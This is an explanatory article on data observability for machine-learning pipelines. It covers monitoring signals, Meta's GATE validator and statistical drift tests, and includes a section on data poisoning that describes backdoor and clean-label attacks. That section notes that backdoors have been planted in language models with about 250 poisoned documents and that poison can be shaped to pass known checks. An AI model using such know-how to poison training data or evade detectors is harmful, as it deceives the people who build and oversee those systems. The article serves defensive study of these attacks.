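# Data observability for detecting poisoned and low-quality data in machine-learning pipelines

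## What data observability is and how data goes wrong

Data observability is the practice of collecting measurements, logs and lineage about data so that people can notice faults and trace them to a cause. Lineage records the inputs and transformations that produced each dataset or model. Data teams began using the term around 2020 for the tables behind company reports and dashboards. In a machine-learning system, such tables also train a model, which can retain what it learned from bad rows after the tables are corrected, until someone retrains it.

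Bad data gets into these systems either through a bug or a careless annotator, or because somebody puts it there on purpose. Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering data so that a model trained on it, or a system that retrieves it, misbehaves.

### One pipeline from end to end

In *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines*, Shankar and Parameswaran (2022) use a small example, a model that predicts from public records of New York taxi rides whether a rider will tip more than 20% of the fare. Each record is one ride with 17 attributes.

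Rides are first collected in partitions, which are time-stamped batches such as a day's records. A team can record when each partition arrived, how many rows it holds, which columns it has and how many values in each column are empty. Cleaning then drops or repairs records, and the useful numbers are how many rows enter and leave each filter. More code turns the cleaned rides into features, the values the model takes as input, such as a rider's average past tip. A team can log when it last refreshed each feature and what range the values fall in.

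Labelling attaches the right answer to each record. For taxi rides, the label follows from the tip, which is known once the ride is over. In many other systems people assign labels by hand, and useful measurements then include how many records fall under each label, how often two annotators disagree and how long the labels take to arrive. Training fits the model to the labelled records. The obvious measurement here is accuracy on records that the team held back from training. The team can also measure the model's representation of an input, which is the vector of internal values that the trained model computes for it. Two records that look alike in a table can have quite different representations, and some methods for finding poisoned data depend on this.

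During serving, when the model answers live requests, the team logs inputs, predictions and response times. Comparing the logged inputs with the training data can reveal training-serving skew, a difference between the two that the pipeline itself causes. It can also reveal drift, a change in the data's distribution over time, which may have nothing to do with the pipeline. For example, more rides start near Times Square on New Year's Eve. Many teams then retrain on the logged data, so a fault in serving can carry over into later training data. Systems built on language models often also have a retrieval store, a collection of documents that the model searches while answering. A bad document there can make answers worse even if the model is never trained on it.

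Few teams measure all of this. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) catalogues what practitioners record, based on seven focus groups with 37 people at six organisations. Teams in six of the seven sessions tracked summary figures for predictions, teams in five tracked them for the inputs served to the model, and teams in only two tracked them for the source tables at the start of the pipeline. The catalogue has no entry for the labelling process. Seven sessions is a small sample, but *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, found a similar concentration on the serving end. None of the 94 sources covered a whole production system.

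Measurements taken late in the pipeline are useful because they catch faults from anywhere upstream, but they don't show where a fault began. One engineer in the focus groups noticed that a model was handling fewer requests, and found only after investigating that a feature somewhere upstream was arriving empty.

### From control theory to data tables

The engineer Rudolf Kálmán coined the word "observability" in 1960. In control theory, it measures how well one can infer a system's internal states from its external outputs. For example, an open water tank with a pressure gauge at the bottom is observable because one can calculate the water level from the pressure.

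Software engineers borrowed the word much later. O'Reilly's *What Is Observability?*, a book chapter by people who also sell observability tools, defines a system as observable if engineers can explain any state it gets into, including ones nobody foresaw, without first shipping new code. Monitoring is narrower, because it only watches for faults that somebody has already thought of. For example, an engineer sets a threshold, say 5% empty values in the tip column, and gets an alert when the data cross it. Data validation means testing a partition against rules or past behaviour before anything uses it. Meta's GATE system does this by comparing summaries of new partitions with those of earlier ones.

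Observability includes both and also stores enough detail to answer questions that come up later. If the alert on the tip column fires, someone will want to know whether the missing values all come from one neighbourhood, as in Shankar and Parameswaran's example, where a power cut in the East Village stops taxi meters there from uploading. The alert alone doesn't show this, so the team can find out only if it kept the records.

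Moses (2020), in *Incident Prevention for Data Teams*, carried the idea over to data in a post for Monte Carlo, a vendor of data observability software. The post names five signals:

- Freshness is how up to date a table is.
- Volume is how much data it holds. A fall from 200 million rows to 5 million deserves an alert.
- Schema is the table's structure, including which columns it has and their types.
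- Distribution concerns the values inside each column, for instance whether the share of empty ones has jumped.
- Lineage links a broken table to the tables upstream that fed it and to those downstream that it has fed in turn.

IBM's *What is data observability?* and the trade outlet TechTarget give the same five pillars, so the list is now more or less standard. It spread more because of vendors than because anyone tested whether these are the right five. Moses modelled them on the "three pillars" of software observability (metrics, logs and traces). O'Reilly rejects those three as a definition, arguing that vendors were describing what they already had to sell, and a similar objection could be made to the five.

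They also suit tables better than training sets. If an annotator mislabels one photograph, the dataset's freshness, row count, columns and lineage stay the same, and its label distribution shifts by only one record.

Evidence that monitoring works in live systems is thin. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 give no formal evaluation and nine evaluate it in live production.

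### Why the failures are silent

Ordinary software often crashes or returns an error when it breaks, but a model that expects miles and receives kilometres returns a prediction as usual. Tracking accuracy would be the direct way to notice the error, but that requires labels, and Shankar and Parameswaran argue that in deployed systems labels tend to arrive late, for only some predictions, or not at all.

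In one example of delayed labels, a model makes three predictions, at times 1, 2 and 5, and their labels arrive at times 3, 4 and 6. Accuracy can't be measured until time 3. It stays at 100% through time 5, even though the prediction made at time 5 is wrong, and drops to 67% at time 6, when the label for that prediction arrives.

Many teams monitor the distributions of features and predictions as a proxy for accuracy, but this produces many false alarms when there are thousands of features and the data change with the seasons. Shankar and Parameswaran suggest estimating accuracy from the training results instead. If a model was right on 80% of training rides in the Financial District and 50% of those in Midtown, and has since made 100 live predictions for the Financial District and 500 for Midtown, its estimated live accuracy is (0.8 × 100 + 0.5 × 500) / 600, or 55%.

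That estimate needs no live labels, but it relies on the assumption that the model still performs as well in each neighbourhood as it did in training. If the distance feature has switched units, the assumption fails, but the estimate stays at 55%.

Practitioners in Leest and colleagues' focus groups described similar problems. One team realised after a few months that a filter had been excluding a quarter of its data. Another spent two weeks tracing a rise in false positive predictions to a configuration change in how source data came in. A practitioner quoted in *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026) described a modified database query that could have cost close to millions of euros. Logging would help with all of these, but it is not always possible. Another practitioner in that study worked with client data so sensitive that the team could not store any of it.

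### Accidents

Shankar and Parameswaran divide the pipeline errors that lower performance into staleness, where values stop changing, and corruption, where they change unexpectedly. Broken logging or a failed job can cause staleness. For example, if the code that recomputes each rider's average tip stops running, the model keeps reading old values. In their example of corruption, an engineer switches to a better maps service that returns distances in kilometres instead of miles.

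Both errors affect a whole column at once, which makes them easier to find than scattered bad rows. A few odd trip distances are normal, but it is unusual for every distance to grow by about 60% overnight. One check they describe measures how many standard deviations a column's mean today is from its average over the past seven days, and treats three or more as a possible error. A unit change can easily trigger this check. A stale column scores zero, the most normal score possible, so staleness needs a separate check for whether the column's mean has stopped varying.

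In one of the more public data accidents, duplicate entries caused software to fail at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites. Cloudflare uses a model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot, and the model reads its features from a file. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions made a database write multiple entries into that file, doubling its size, according to a statement by Cloudflare's chief executive Matthew Prince that Willison (2025) quotes. The larger file exceeded a size limit in the software on Cloudflare's machines, and the software failed. Computer Weekly reported that no attack was involved. If the file had stayed within the limit, the duplicates might have gone unnoticed for some time.

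Faults also come from outside an organization. In May 2022, Unity Software discovered that it had been taking in bad data from a large customer. IBM, a data observability vendor, puts the lost revenue at $110 million.

Wrong labels barely show in summary statistics unless there are many of them. When an annotator misreads an image or an instruction, the record gets the wrong label, but its other values look normal.

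### Poisoning

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 100 papers on poisoning and groups the attacks by the attacker's goal. Indiscriminate poisoning makes the model produce more errors across inputs generally. Targeted poisoning causes errors on a few inputs that the attacker has picked. Backdoor poisoning trains the model to misbehave only when an input contains a pattern the attacker has chosen, called the trigger.

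NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first backdoor attack to 2017. The trigger was a small patch, and the poisoned classifier assigned any image with that patch to a class the attacker had chosen.

NIST notes that indiscriminate poisoning usually shows up in standard performance metrics because it lowers them so much, whereas targeted poisoning is notoriously hard to defend against. A model with a backdoor can also pass an accuracy test, since the test records do not normally contain the trigger.

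Checking labels helps against only some poisoned data. A clean-label poison is a poisoned example whose label looks correct to a human reviewer. Attackers have to use this kind of poison when they can supply data but don't control the labels. NIST considers this situation realistic and gives the example of malware classifiers, where attackers can submit files to a threat-intelligence platform but the labels come from antivirus signatures or another outside process.

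Retraining gives attackers an ongoing opportunity to poison a model. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot meant to learn language from its users, learned offensive statements from them, which Cinà and colleagues count as a real case of poisoning. NIST describes a similar risk in industrial plants, where operators often retrain attack detectors on recent sensor readings to keep up with drift. An attacker who can influence those readings may train the detector to miss a later attack.

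### Why the cause matters for detection

A unit conversion bug can produce values far outside the usual range because nothing keeps them within, say, three standard deviations of the old mean. Someone poisoning a dataset can deliberately stay within that range, and an attacker who knows or guesses the checks can choose data that will pass them.

A check that caught nine of last year's ten unit changes will probably catch most of next year's. Past success is much weaker evidence that a check will catch poison, because the next attacker may have read about the check. Data sanitisation, the removal of suspicious records before training, relies on poisoned samples typically differing from the rest, as NIST points out, and the attacker partly controls how much they differ.

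Accidental and deliberate faults can be hard to tell apart from the data values alone. Accidental faults can be subtle, as when a stale column looks normal, and deliberate poisoning can be crude. A mislabelled photograph looks the same whether the annotator made a mistake or lied. Distinguishing them requires provenance, the record of where data came from and who supplied it.

### Counting a detector's mistakes

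Whatever the cause of bad data, a detector can miss bad records and flag good ones. For example, if 10 of 1,000 records are bad, a detector might flag 9 of the bad records along with 99 good ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad records | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Good records | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

The true-positive rate, also called recall, is the share of bad items that the detector flags, here 9 out of 10, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of good items that it flags, here 99 out of 990, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are bad, here 9 out of 108, or about 8%. The base rate is the share of all items that are bad, here 1%.

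A 90% true-positive rate sounds respectable, yet whoever reviews the flagged records will go through eleven good ones for every bad one. The low base rate is responsible. Writing b for it, and TPR and FPR for the true-positive and false-positive rates:

precision = (TPR × b) / (TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b))

The same detector's precision falls below 1% if only one record in 1,000 is bad instead of ten. With ten bad records in 1,000, it could flag only 9 good records if half its flags were to be correct, a false-positive rate of about 0.9%.

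The same arithmetic applies when the items are partitions or alerts. Teams in two of Leest and colleagues' sessions complained that extensive monitoring gave them many false positives. One of those teams now acts only when several signals shift together, such as the share of empty values in a feature and the distribution of predictions. That should raise precision, but also cause the team to miss any fault that shifts only one signal.

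Accidents often corrupt a large share of the data, since a change of units affects every record in the partition. An attacker chooses what share to corrupt and has good reason to keep it small. Researchers have planted backdoors in language models with as few as 250 poisoned documents.

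## Rules and summary statistics for incoming batches

Teams validate a new partition either against written rules or against summaries of earlier partitions.

### Schemas and declared constraints

A schema specifies a table's columns and their types, and often the range of values allowed. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Breck, Zinkevich and colleagues, 2019) describes a schema-based system at Google that hundreds of product teams used to check several petabytes of data a day. In the taxi example, a schema could require every trip distance to be a number of at least zero, so a record with a distance of −3 or "unknown" would fail.

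Amazon's Deequ tests constraints that an engineer declares about a column or a whole table. Kramer, Restat and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Next Generation Data Engineering Pipelines*, give two examples: isComplete, which checks a column for missing values, and hasSize, which checks the number of records. An engineer could declare that the pickup-time column is complete and that each day's partition holds at least 100,000 rides. If an upload breaks off after 5,000 rides, each ride may satisfy the schema, but the partition fails the size constraint.

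A record can satisfy a schema and still be wrong. In their Carnegie Mellon University course slides *Data Quality*, Kaestner and Vasilescu (2025) call a schema a "very low bar for data quality". Their examples of bad values include "USA" in a city column and the phone number 999-9999999, which stands in for a missing one. Both values have the right type, so catching them takes rules about what the values mean. These rules often involve several columns, such as requiring a ZIP code to belong to the city in the same record.

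Such rules soon become hard to write. *Automated Data Quality Validation in an End-to-End GNN Framework* (Dong, Palpanas and Sahri, 2025) illustrates this with four invented records.

| Record | What is wrong | A rule that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| John, 110, truck driver | Implausible age | An upper limit on age |
| Jane, 40, "Softwera Engneer" | Misspelt occupation | A list of allowed occupations |
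| Alice, 35, lives in Toronto, USA | City and country conflict | A list of cities by country |
| Bob, 30, chef, income type "pensioner" | Age and income type conflict | A rule linking age to income type |

An age limit of 100 would catch John but also reject real people over 100, and a limit of 120 would let John through. According to Dong and colleagues, Deequ and Google's validation tool can generate constraints that catch John and Jane automatically. An expert would have to write the rule for Alice, and existing automated tools often miss Bob.

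Their own system, DQuaG, instead learns how columns relate to one another. They train a neural network to reconstruct the records in a clean table, then treat a new record as suspect if its reconstruction error is higher than that of 95% of the clean records. DQuaG flags a new dataset if more than 6% of its records are suspect, so it would usually not flag one in which a fault affects fewer than about one record in a hundred. The training table must already be clean, because the network will learn any errors in it as normal.

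### Why hand-written rules fall behind

*Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) reports that pipelines at Meta can have tens of thousands of features. At one minute per rule, an engineer would need about eight working weeks to write one rule for each of 20,000 features, and the data would keep changing in the meantime.

Meta already had schema validation and constraint checks, but these did not catch its model failures precisely enough. Engineers had to list the features and constraints for their own pipelines, and couldn't keep this up as the data changed and people left. They were often responsible for features somebody else had created, so they had little basis for choosing a sensible range.

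Engineers at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, had a similar problem with patterns for text columns, such as the format of a date. *Automatic String Data Validation with Pattern Discovery* (2024) reports that incorrect data caused many service crashes there. People had to write the patterns by hand, verify them, and rewrite them whenever the format drifted.

Deequ profiles existing data and suggests rules, or constraints, based on the profile, as Schelter, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Deequ Data Quality Validation for Machine Learning Pipelines*. If a column has only a few distinct values, Deequ suggests requiring future values to be among those already seen, according to Fast Forward Labs' *Two Approaches for Data Validation in ML Production* (2019). A separate model predicts constraints from the table's name and each column's name and type.

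Somebody still has to review the suggested constraints, because they can reject valid data and accept errors. Suppose the taxi table has a payment column containing "card" and "cash". The suggested constraint would allow only those two values, so the first ride paid for through an app would violate it even though nothing is wrong. If the column also contained the misspelling "crad" when the software generated the constraint, "crad" would pass from then on.

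### Rules from a language model

Language models can also write data tests, and a small experiment from May 2026 suggests that they can save some work. In *A Multi-Layer Testing Framework for Automated Data Quality Assurance*, Gargouri and Reza (2026) planted 16 anomalies in tables of English Premier League football matches and compared three sets of rules.

| Rule set | Damaged identifiers (4) | Wrong or missing content (6) | Mixed faults (6) | All (16) |
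|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic human-written rules | 4 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Expanded human-written rules | 4 | 6 | 6 | 16 |
| Basic rules plus a language model's tests | 4 | 6 | 6 | 16 |

The basic rules caught missing and duplicate identifiers, but no content errors such as an empty team name or an invalid match status. The language model, GPT-4.1-mini, received the column names, their types and some sample rows, and wrote 25 tests in about 11 seconds. Gargouri and Reza judged nine useful and four redundant. The other 12 ran but added nothing. When they regenerated the tests five times, the combined set caught all 16 anomalies each time.

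The paper's main result is a 129% improvement over the basic rules, but people who wrote more rules did as well as the language model. The benefit of using the model was therefore the time it saved them.

The evaluation was also easy, since no table had more than 100 rows and none of the anomalies was a gradual change over time. The paper acknowledges auditing the tests' usefulness on the same anomaly batches used to generate them. It gives no false-positive rate, which would matter a great deal with 20,000 features. A column name like match_status also gives a language model a strong hint about what belongs in the column, and feature names inside a company may be much less helpful.

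### Comparing a partition with the past week

A rule needs a threshold, and one threshold rarely suits every column. Meta originally encouraged engineers to set alerts on completeness, the share of a feature's values that are not empty. If completeness fell by more than 30%, the engineer on call got a notification. The alerts produced so many false alarms that engineers silenced them. Some found that adjusting the threshold by hand improved precision, but this took a lot of work, and engineers eventually gave up on the method.

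Part of the difficulty is that accuracy usually stays the same when an unimportant feature goes empty, as Shankar and colleagues note, so even a correct alert about the data may be a false alarm about the model. But a 30% threshold is far too lax for a feature whose completeness barely varies.

The seven-day check that Shankar and Parameswaran describe adapts the limit to each feature, and its result is called a z-score. Let Q(t) be some statistic for a feature on day t, such as its completeness. With a window of seven days:

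mean(t) = (Q(t−1) + Q(t−2) + … + Q(t−7)) / 7

z(t) = (Q(t) − mean(t)) / sd(t)

Here sd(t) is the standard deviation of the same seven earlier values. Suppose that a feature's completeness over the past week was 0.98, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.98, and that today it is 0.90. The mean is 0.9786 and the standard deviation 0.0064, so:

z = (0.90 − 0.9786) / 0.0064 ≈ −12

Today's completeness is about 12 standard deviations below the mean, but that is a drop of only 8%, so the 30% rule is not triggered. Completeness would have to fall below about 0.69 to trigger it.

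Z-scores produce false alarms again when there are many features. If a statistic's daily values behave like independent draws from a normal distribution, about 0.3% of them lie more than three standard deviations from the mean. That figure assumes the mean and standard deviation are known. Estimating both from only seven days of data raises it to about 4%. Six statistics for each of 20,000 features give 120,000 z-scores a day, so nearly 5,000 would be above 3 or below −3 on a day when nothing was wrong.

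A rolling window can also miss slow changes. Suppose completeness starts at 0.98 and falls by 0.01 every day. Once the window contains only days of decline, the mean is 0.04 above today's value and the standard deviation is 0.02, so z is −2 every day. A steeper steady decline increases that gap and the standard deviation in proportion, so z is still −2. Completeness could fall 30 percentage points in a month without z ever reaching −3. A fixed rule that completeness must be at least 0.90 would fire on the ninth day.

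This insensitivity is partly deliberate. Some features, such as a photo's total number of views, only go up, and Shankar and colleagues did not want to flag that as an error. A team that also wants to catch slow decay can keep a few fixed limits for the features it cares about most.

### GATE step by step

GATE, which Shankar and colleagues built at Meta, reduces false alarms by checking groups of features. It uses stored summaries of each day's partition because a single partition can hold several petabytes.

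**Summaries.** For every feature, GATE computes six statistics:

- completeness
- the mean
- the standard deviation
- the approximate number of distinct values
- the share of records that have the most common value
- the Wasserstein distance from the previous partition, a measure of how much the whole distribution has moved

It turns each of them into a z-score against the previous seven days and drops the sign, so that −12 becomes 12.

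GATE uses about a month of past summaries to cluster features whose statistics tend to move together. For each of the six statistics, it calculates how strongly each pair of features varies together, then uses principal component analysis to estimate how many separate patterns would account for 95% of the variation. The largest of the six estimates is the number of clusters, v. GATE then uses spectral clustering to assign each feature to exactly one cluster.

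**One row per day.** Within each cluster, GATE averages the z-scores for each statistic. If cluster j contains n features, its value for statistic s on day t is:

c(j, s, t) = (sum of |z| for statistic s over the n features in cluster j) / n

Writing these averages side by side gives a row x(t) of 6v numbers that describes the whole partition.

**Distance to earlier days.** GATE measures how far today's row is from each earlier row. One of the two distances that the team tried is the sum of the absolute differences between the two rows:

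d(t, i) = |x₁(t) − x₁(i)| + |x₂(t) − x₂(i)| + … + |x₆ᵥ(t) − x₆ᵥ(i)|

The score for the day is the average distance to the m closest earlier partitions that had no known fault, where m is a fixed fraction of the days so far:

score(t) = (sum of the m smallest d(t, i)) / m

If the score is unusually high compared with previous days' scores, GATE raises an alert, and an engineer can stop the newly trained model from going into production.

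A small example has two clusters and one statistic, completeness. Three ordinary days have the rows (0.8, 1.1), (1.0, 0.7) and (0.9, 1.2), with pairwise distances between 0.2 and 0.6. Today every feature in the first cluster has lost values as in the earlier calculation, with a z-score of about 12.3, so today's row is (12.3, 1.0). Its distance to each ordinary day's row is 11.6, so the score is 11.6 and GATE raises an alert.

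Comparing today's data with the most similar earlier days, rather than with an average of all earlier days, helps account for regular patterns. People use apps differently at weekends, so a Saturday can look odd next to the past week's average but normal next to another Saturday. Holidays are harder because the records may not include last year's holiday.

Averaging within clusters explains both GATE's higher precision and a weakness. Meta's data scientists often create many versions of one measurement, such as whether somebody watched a video for at least 1, 2 or 5 seconds. If the logging behind them breaks, all of these features change together and the cluster's average jumps. But if only one feature in a cluster of 40 breaks, with a z-score of 12 while the other 39 stay at 1, the average rises from 1 to less than 1.3, which GATE could easily miss. Shankar and colleagues observe that an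 engineering bug typically breaks a single feature. GATE is therefore better suited to detecting faults in shared logging than mistakes in one feature's code.

GATE also needs time to collect past partitions. In the first week of a deployment, its alerts looked almost random, and the team suggests using simpler checks until there is enough history.

### The Instagram case study

Shankar and colleagues tested GATE on two Instagram pipelines that predicted whether a user would click on recommended media. Each dataset had more than 20,000 features and about 30 daily partitions. One covered 5 June to 5 July 2022 and the other 15 July to 15 August, according to the conference version, *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2023).

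A day counted as a failure if the model's error on live predictions rose too far above its recent average, if its predicted probabilities no longer matched how often people clicked, or if the click rate fell sharply. There were three sets of thresholds, from mild to severe. Depending on the set, 17% to 33% of days in the June dataset were failures, compared with 44% to 59% in the July dataset.

The main measure was precision at 90% recall, which is the precision when the alert threshold is just low enough to catch 90% of failures. Engineers at Meta had no use for a system that missed most failures, and would ignore one whose alerts were usually wrong.

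The baseline was an earlier method by Redyuk and colleagues (2021), which also compares summaries of partitions but rescales all the numbers in a summary together, so the smallest becomes 0 and the largest 1. When features have very different scales, this can make an unchanged feature appear to have changed. In one example, the mean of one feature falls from 284,448 to 300, while another feature's mean stays at 1,993. Because 1,993 is now the largest number in the summary, its rescaled value jumps from near 0 to 1. GATE avoids this problem by comparing each statistic only with its own past values.

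GATE improved precision at 90% recall 2.9-fold over the baseline on the June dataset and 1.3-fold on the July dataset. The paper reports the average, a 2.1-fold gain. The July dataset left much less room for improvement. With the mildest thresholds, 59% of its days were failures, so a method that raised an alert every day would have had 59% precision, and a perfect method could have improved on that only 1.7-fold. On the same dataset, the baseline did slightly better than GATE in precision averaged over all alert thresholds.

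Shankar and colleagues say that most of their pipelines rarely fail, so the June result is more relevant, but it depends on very few failures. At the most severe thresholds, 17% of about 30 days failed, or roughly five days. If a method catches all five, a single false alarm lowers its precision from 100% to 83%. At the same thresholds, a simpler check using only the Wasserstein distance did as well as GATE. The measure also relies on an alert threshold chosen with hindsight, whereas an engineer has to set one before knowing which days were bad.

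The case study gives one example of GATE helping with a diagnosis. A pipeline's performance had dropped, and after several days nobody had found the cause. The model had more than 10,000 features, and most had at least one unusual statistic, so a list of anomalies didn't narrow the search. GATE can rank clusters of features by how unusual they are, then rank the features within each cluster. Many features in the top cluster had names related to audio, which pointed to an audio bug. The team does not say that an alert had caught the bug before performance fell.

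Defining failure by the model's performance makes sense for preventing bad releases, but it leaves out most targeted poisoning. A partition containing a backdoor that doesn't affect ordinary predictions would not count as corrupted, however harmful the backdoor was. The backdoor would also be hard to see in the summary statistics. In a partition of a million records, leaving a feature empty in 250 of them lowers that feature's completeness by 0.00025, about 0.04 standard deviations in the example above.

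### Why a held-out set can pass a broken model

Meta already tested each retrained model on a small held-out part of the latest data, and replaced the old model only if the new one predicted that data well. This test catches many training problems, but the held-out records come from the same partitions as the training records, so a fault in the data usually affects both.

If a team retrains the taxi model on data collected after the maps service switches from miles to kilometres, the model learns from distances in kilometres. It passes its test because the held-out rides are in kilometres too. If an engineer then notices the change and converts the distances back to miles, a ride of 10 kilometres arrives as 6.2. The model treats it as a much shorter trip, so correcting the data makes its predictions worse.

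Shankar and colleagues give an example of the same sequence involving sound in the Facebook app. If a release breaks the audio, the app may record the sound as muted for everyone who has updated. A model retrained on those records can do badly again once the sound is fixed. Meta's engineers often took longer to find and fix such a bug than the few hours or days between retraining jobs, so a model could easily train on bad data before anyone intervened.

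Testing the new model on a held-out set from before the fault would reveal the unit change, but it would also penalise the model for learning real changes in behaviour, which is the purpose of retraining. Checking the partition before release avoids this problem, although each false alarm still holds back a good model and leaves an older one in use.

### Unity and Equifax

Which check could have flagged the customer's advertising data depends on how the data were wrong, and we cannot infer that from the size of Unity's 2022 loss.

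Suppose the customer supplied a tenth of the rows, and the completeness of some feature in those rows fell from 0.98 to 0.58. Completeness for the whole column would fall by only 0.04. The 30% rule would miss this, but the z-score, calculated from the same past week as before, would be about −6. Applying the 30% rule to each customer separately would also catch the drop, because this customer's completeness fell by 41%. If the rows were instead complete and plausible but wrong, for instance crediting purchases to the wrong adverts, neither check would be likely to raise an alert. Unity would have needed independent data to compare them with, such as payment records.

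The credit bureau Equifax issued wrong credit scores in the same year. Checks on the data arriving from lenders could have caught this only if those data were already wrong. If Equifax's own code miscalculated an input to the scores, the checks would have needed to cover the calculated columns too. Even then, an error affecting a small share of people might hardly change a column's mean. Recalculating a sample of scores with separate code would be a more direct test, since it can reveal a wrong score even when the distribution looks normal.

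## Statistical tests for a change in the data

A distribution can change while its mean stays the same. For example, very short and very long taxi rides could both become more common without changing the average distance. Statistical tests for drift compare the whole distributions of an old sample, usually the training data, and a new partition.

Most tests produce a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if both samples came from the same distribution. A team picks a significance level, typically 5%, and raises an alarm when the p-value falls below it. At the 5% level, about 5% of tests on unchanged data will raise a false alarm.

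### Three distances on one histogram

Suppose that every ride in a small dataset is shorter than four miles, and a team counts the rides in one-mile bins.

| Distance (miles) | Old share | New share | Old cumulative share | New cumulative share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 1–2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 2–3 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
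| 3–4 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

**Population stability index.** Banks use this index (PSI) to check whether current customers still resemble the people on whose records they built a credit model. Its formula, as given by du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, is:

PSI = sum over bins of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

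For the taxi histogram, the four terms are 0.041, 0, 0.009 and 0.014, so PSI is 0.064. By the usual rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, so the new rides pass. A value from 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and a higher value means a substantial one.

**Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance.** Let F(x) be the share of records with a value of x or less. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest gap between the old and new versions of F:

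D = largest value of |F_new(x) − F_old(x)|

Here D is 0.10. With n old records and m new ones, the test raises an alarm at the 5% level if D exceeds about 1.358 × √(1/n + 1/m). That threshold is 0.19 for 100 rides in each sample and 0.019 for 10,000 in each, so a D of 0.10 raises an alarm only with the larger samples. The test needs no formula for the shape of the distribution, as *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning* (2025) explains, which makes it convenient for thousands of dissimilar columns. It needs ordered values, so it doesn't suit a column of payment types.

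The **Wasserstein distance** is the area between the two cumulative curves. If we place every ride at the middle of its bin, the area is 1 mile × (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.05), or 0.25 miles. It is also the smallest average distance we would have to move the old rides to produce the new histogram.

Outliers affect the Wasserstein distance much more than they affect the KS statistic, D. If a bug records 1% of rides as 1,000 miles long, D rises by at most 0.01, but the Wasserstein distance is about 10 miles. Shankar and colleagues found that Wasserstein did better than KS at Meta, but that such tests were too slow for their largest datasets. To get a p-value, they had to shuffle old and new data together many times and recompute the distance each time, for up to hundreds of thousands of columns.

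### What the PSI rule leaves out

The KS test and the PSI rule give different results on 10,000 rides because the KS test measures how strong the evidence is for any change, while the PSI rule measures how big the change is.

With enough data, a statistical test can find strong evidence of a change that is too small to matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, 50% of 100,000 customers are men when a bank builds its model, and 50.5% of another 100,000 are men when the bank reviews it. The KS test gives a p-value of 0.15%, which is low enough to raise an alarm, but PSI is only 0.0001, which indicates almost no change.

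The PSI rule has the opposite weakness, since it ignores how much data there is. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, points out that people use the benchmarks without reference to their error rates. When nothing has changed, random variation alone gives an average PSI of roughly:

(number of bins − 1) × (1/n + 1/m)

With ten bins, a very large old sample and only 50 new records, the expected population stability index is 0.18 even if the data has not changed, which counts as a small change under the rule of thumb. With 5,000 new records, it is 0.002. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) reports that using the fixed thresholds leads to rebuilding a model too often when samples are small and not often enough when they are large.

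A simulation can supply a threshold that suits the sample size. A team draws a batch of that size at random from the old shares, calculates its PSI, and repeats this thousands of times. The value that only 5% of the simulated batches exceed becomes the alarm threshold.

PSI also becomes infinite if a bin is empty in one sample and occupied in the other. For example, a single ride paid for through a new app would make the payment column's PSI infinite. Software usually avoids the problem by replacing zero with a small number, but the result then depends on the number chosen.

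### Comparing whole records

Tests on single columns miss changes in how columns relate to each other. If a faulty join gives each ride another ride's fare, the distances and fares each keep the same distribution, but long rides now often have low fares. Detecting this error requires a test on both columns together.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) does this by comparing pairs of records. It needs a kernel, a function that scores how similar two records are. A common choice gives 1 for identical records and nearly 0 for distant ones:

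k(x, y) = exp(−(distance between x and y)² / σ)

The estimate then combines three averages:

MMD² = average k among old pairs + average k among new pairs − 2 × average k between old and new

Suppose two old records have the values 1 and 2, two new records have the values 4 and 5, and σ is 1. The similarity within each pair is 0.37, and the average similarity between old and new records is 0.005, so MMD² is about 0.73. If both samples came from the same distribution, old records would on average resemble new ones as much as they resemble each other, and the estimate would be near zero.

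*Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives an equivalent definition of MMD as the largest difference between a function's averages on the two distributions, across all functions in a class fixed by the kernel. The choice of kernel therefore determines which changes the test can detect easily. The number of pairs limits the test in practice, because two samples of 1,000 records require about 2 million comparisons and two samples of a million require about 2 trillion.

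One can also train a classifier to tell old records from new ones. The procedure in Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, has five steps:

1. Take equally many old and new records, and label the old ones 0 and the new ones 1.
2. Shuffle them and set some aside for testing.
3. Train a classifier on the rest to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the records set aside.
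5. Raise an alarm if the accuracy is too far above 50%.

If the data hasn't changed, the classifier can only guess, so its accuracy on n test records approximately follows a normal distribution with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). For 10,000 test records, the standard deviation is half a percentage point and the 5% threshold is an accuracy of 50.8%. If the classifier's true accuracy is 51%, it has about a 64% chance of crossing the threshold, according to Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula for the test's power.

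This test can also help with diagnosis, because the team can look at the records the classifier most confidently labels as new and at the features it relies on. If the classifier separates the samples almost entirely by trip distance, an engineer knows to check that column. However, records used to train the classifier can't also be used to test it, so the method is weak when a batch is small.

### An early comparison on images

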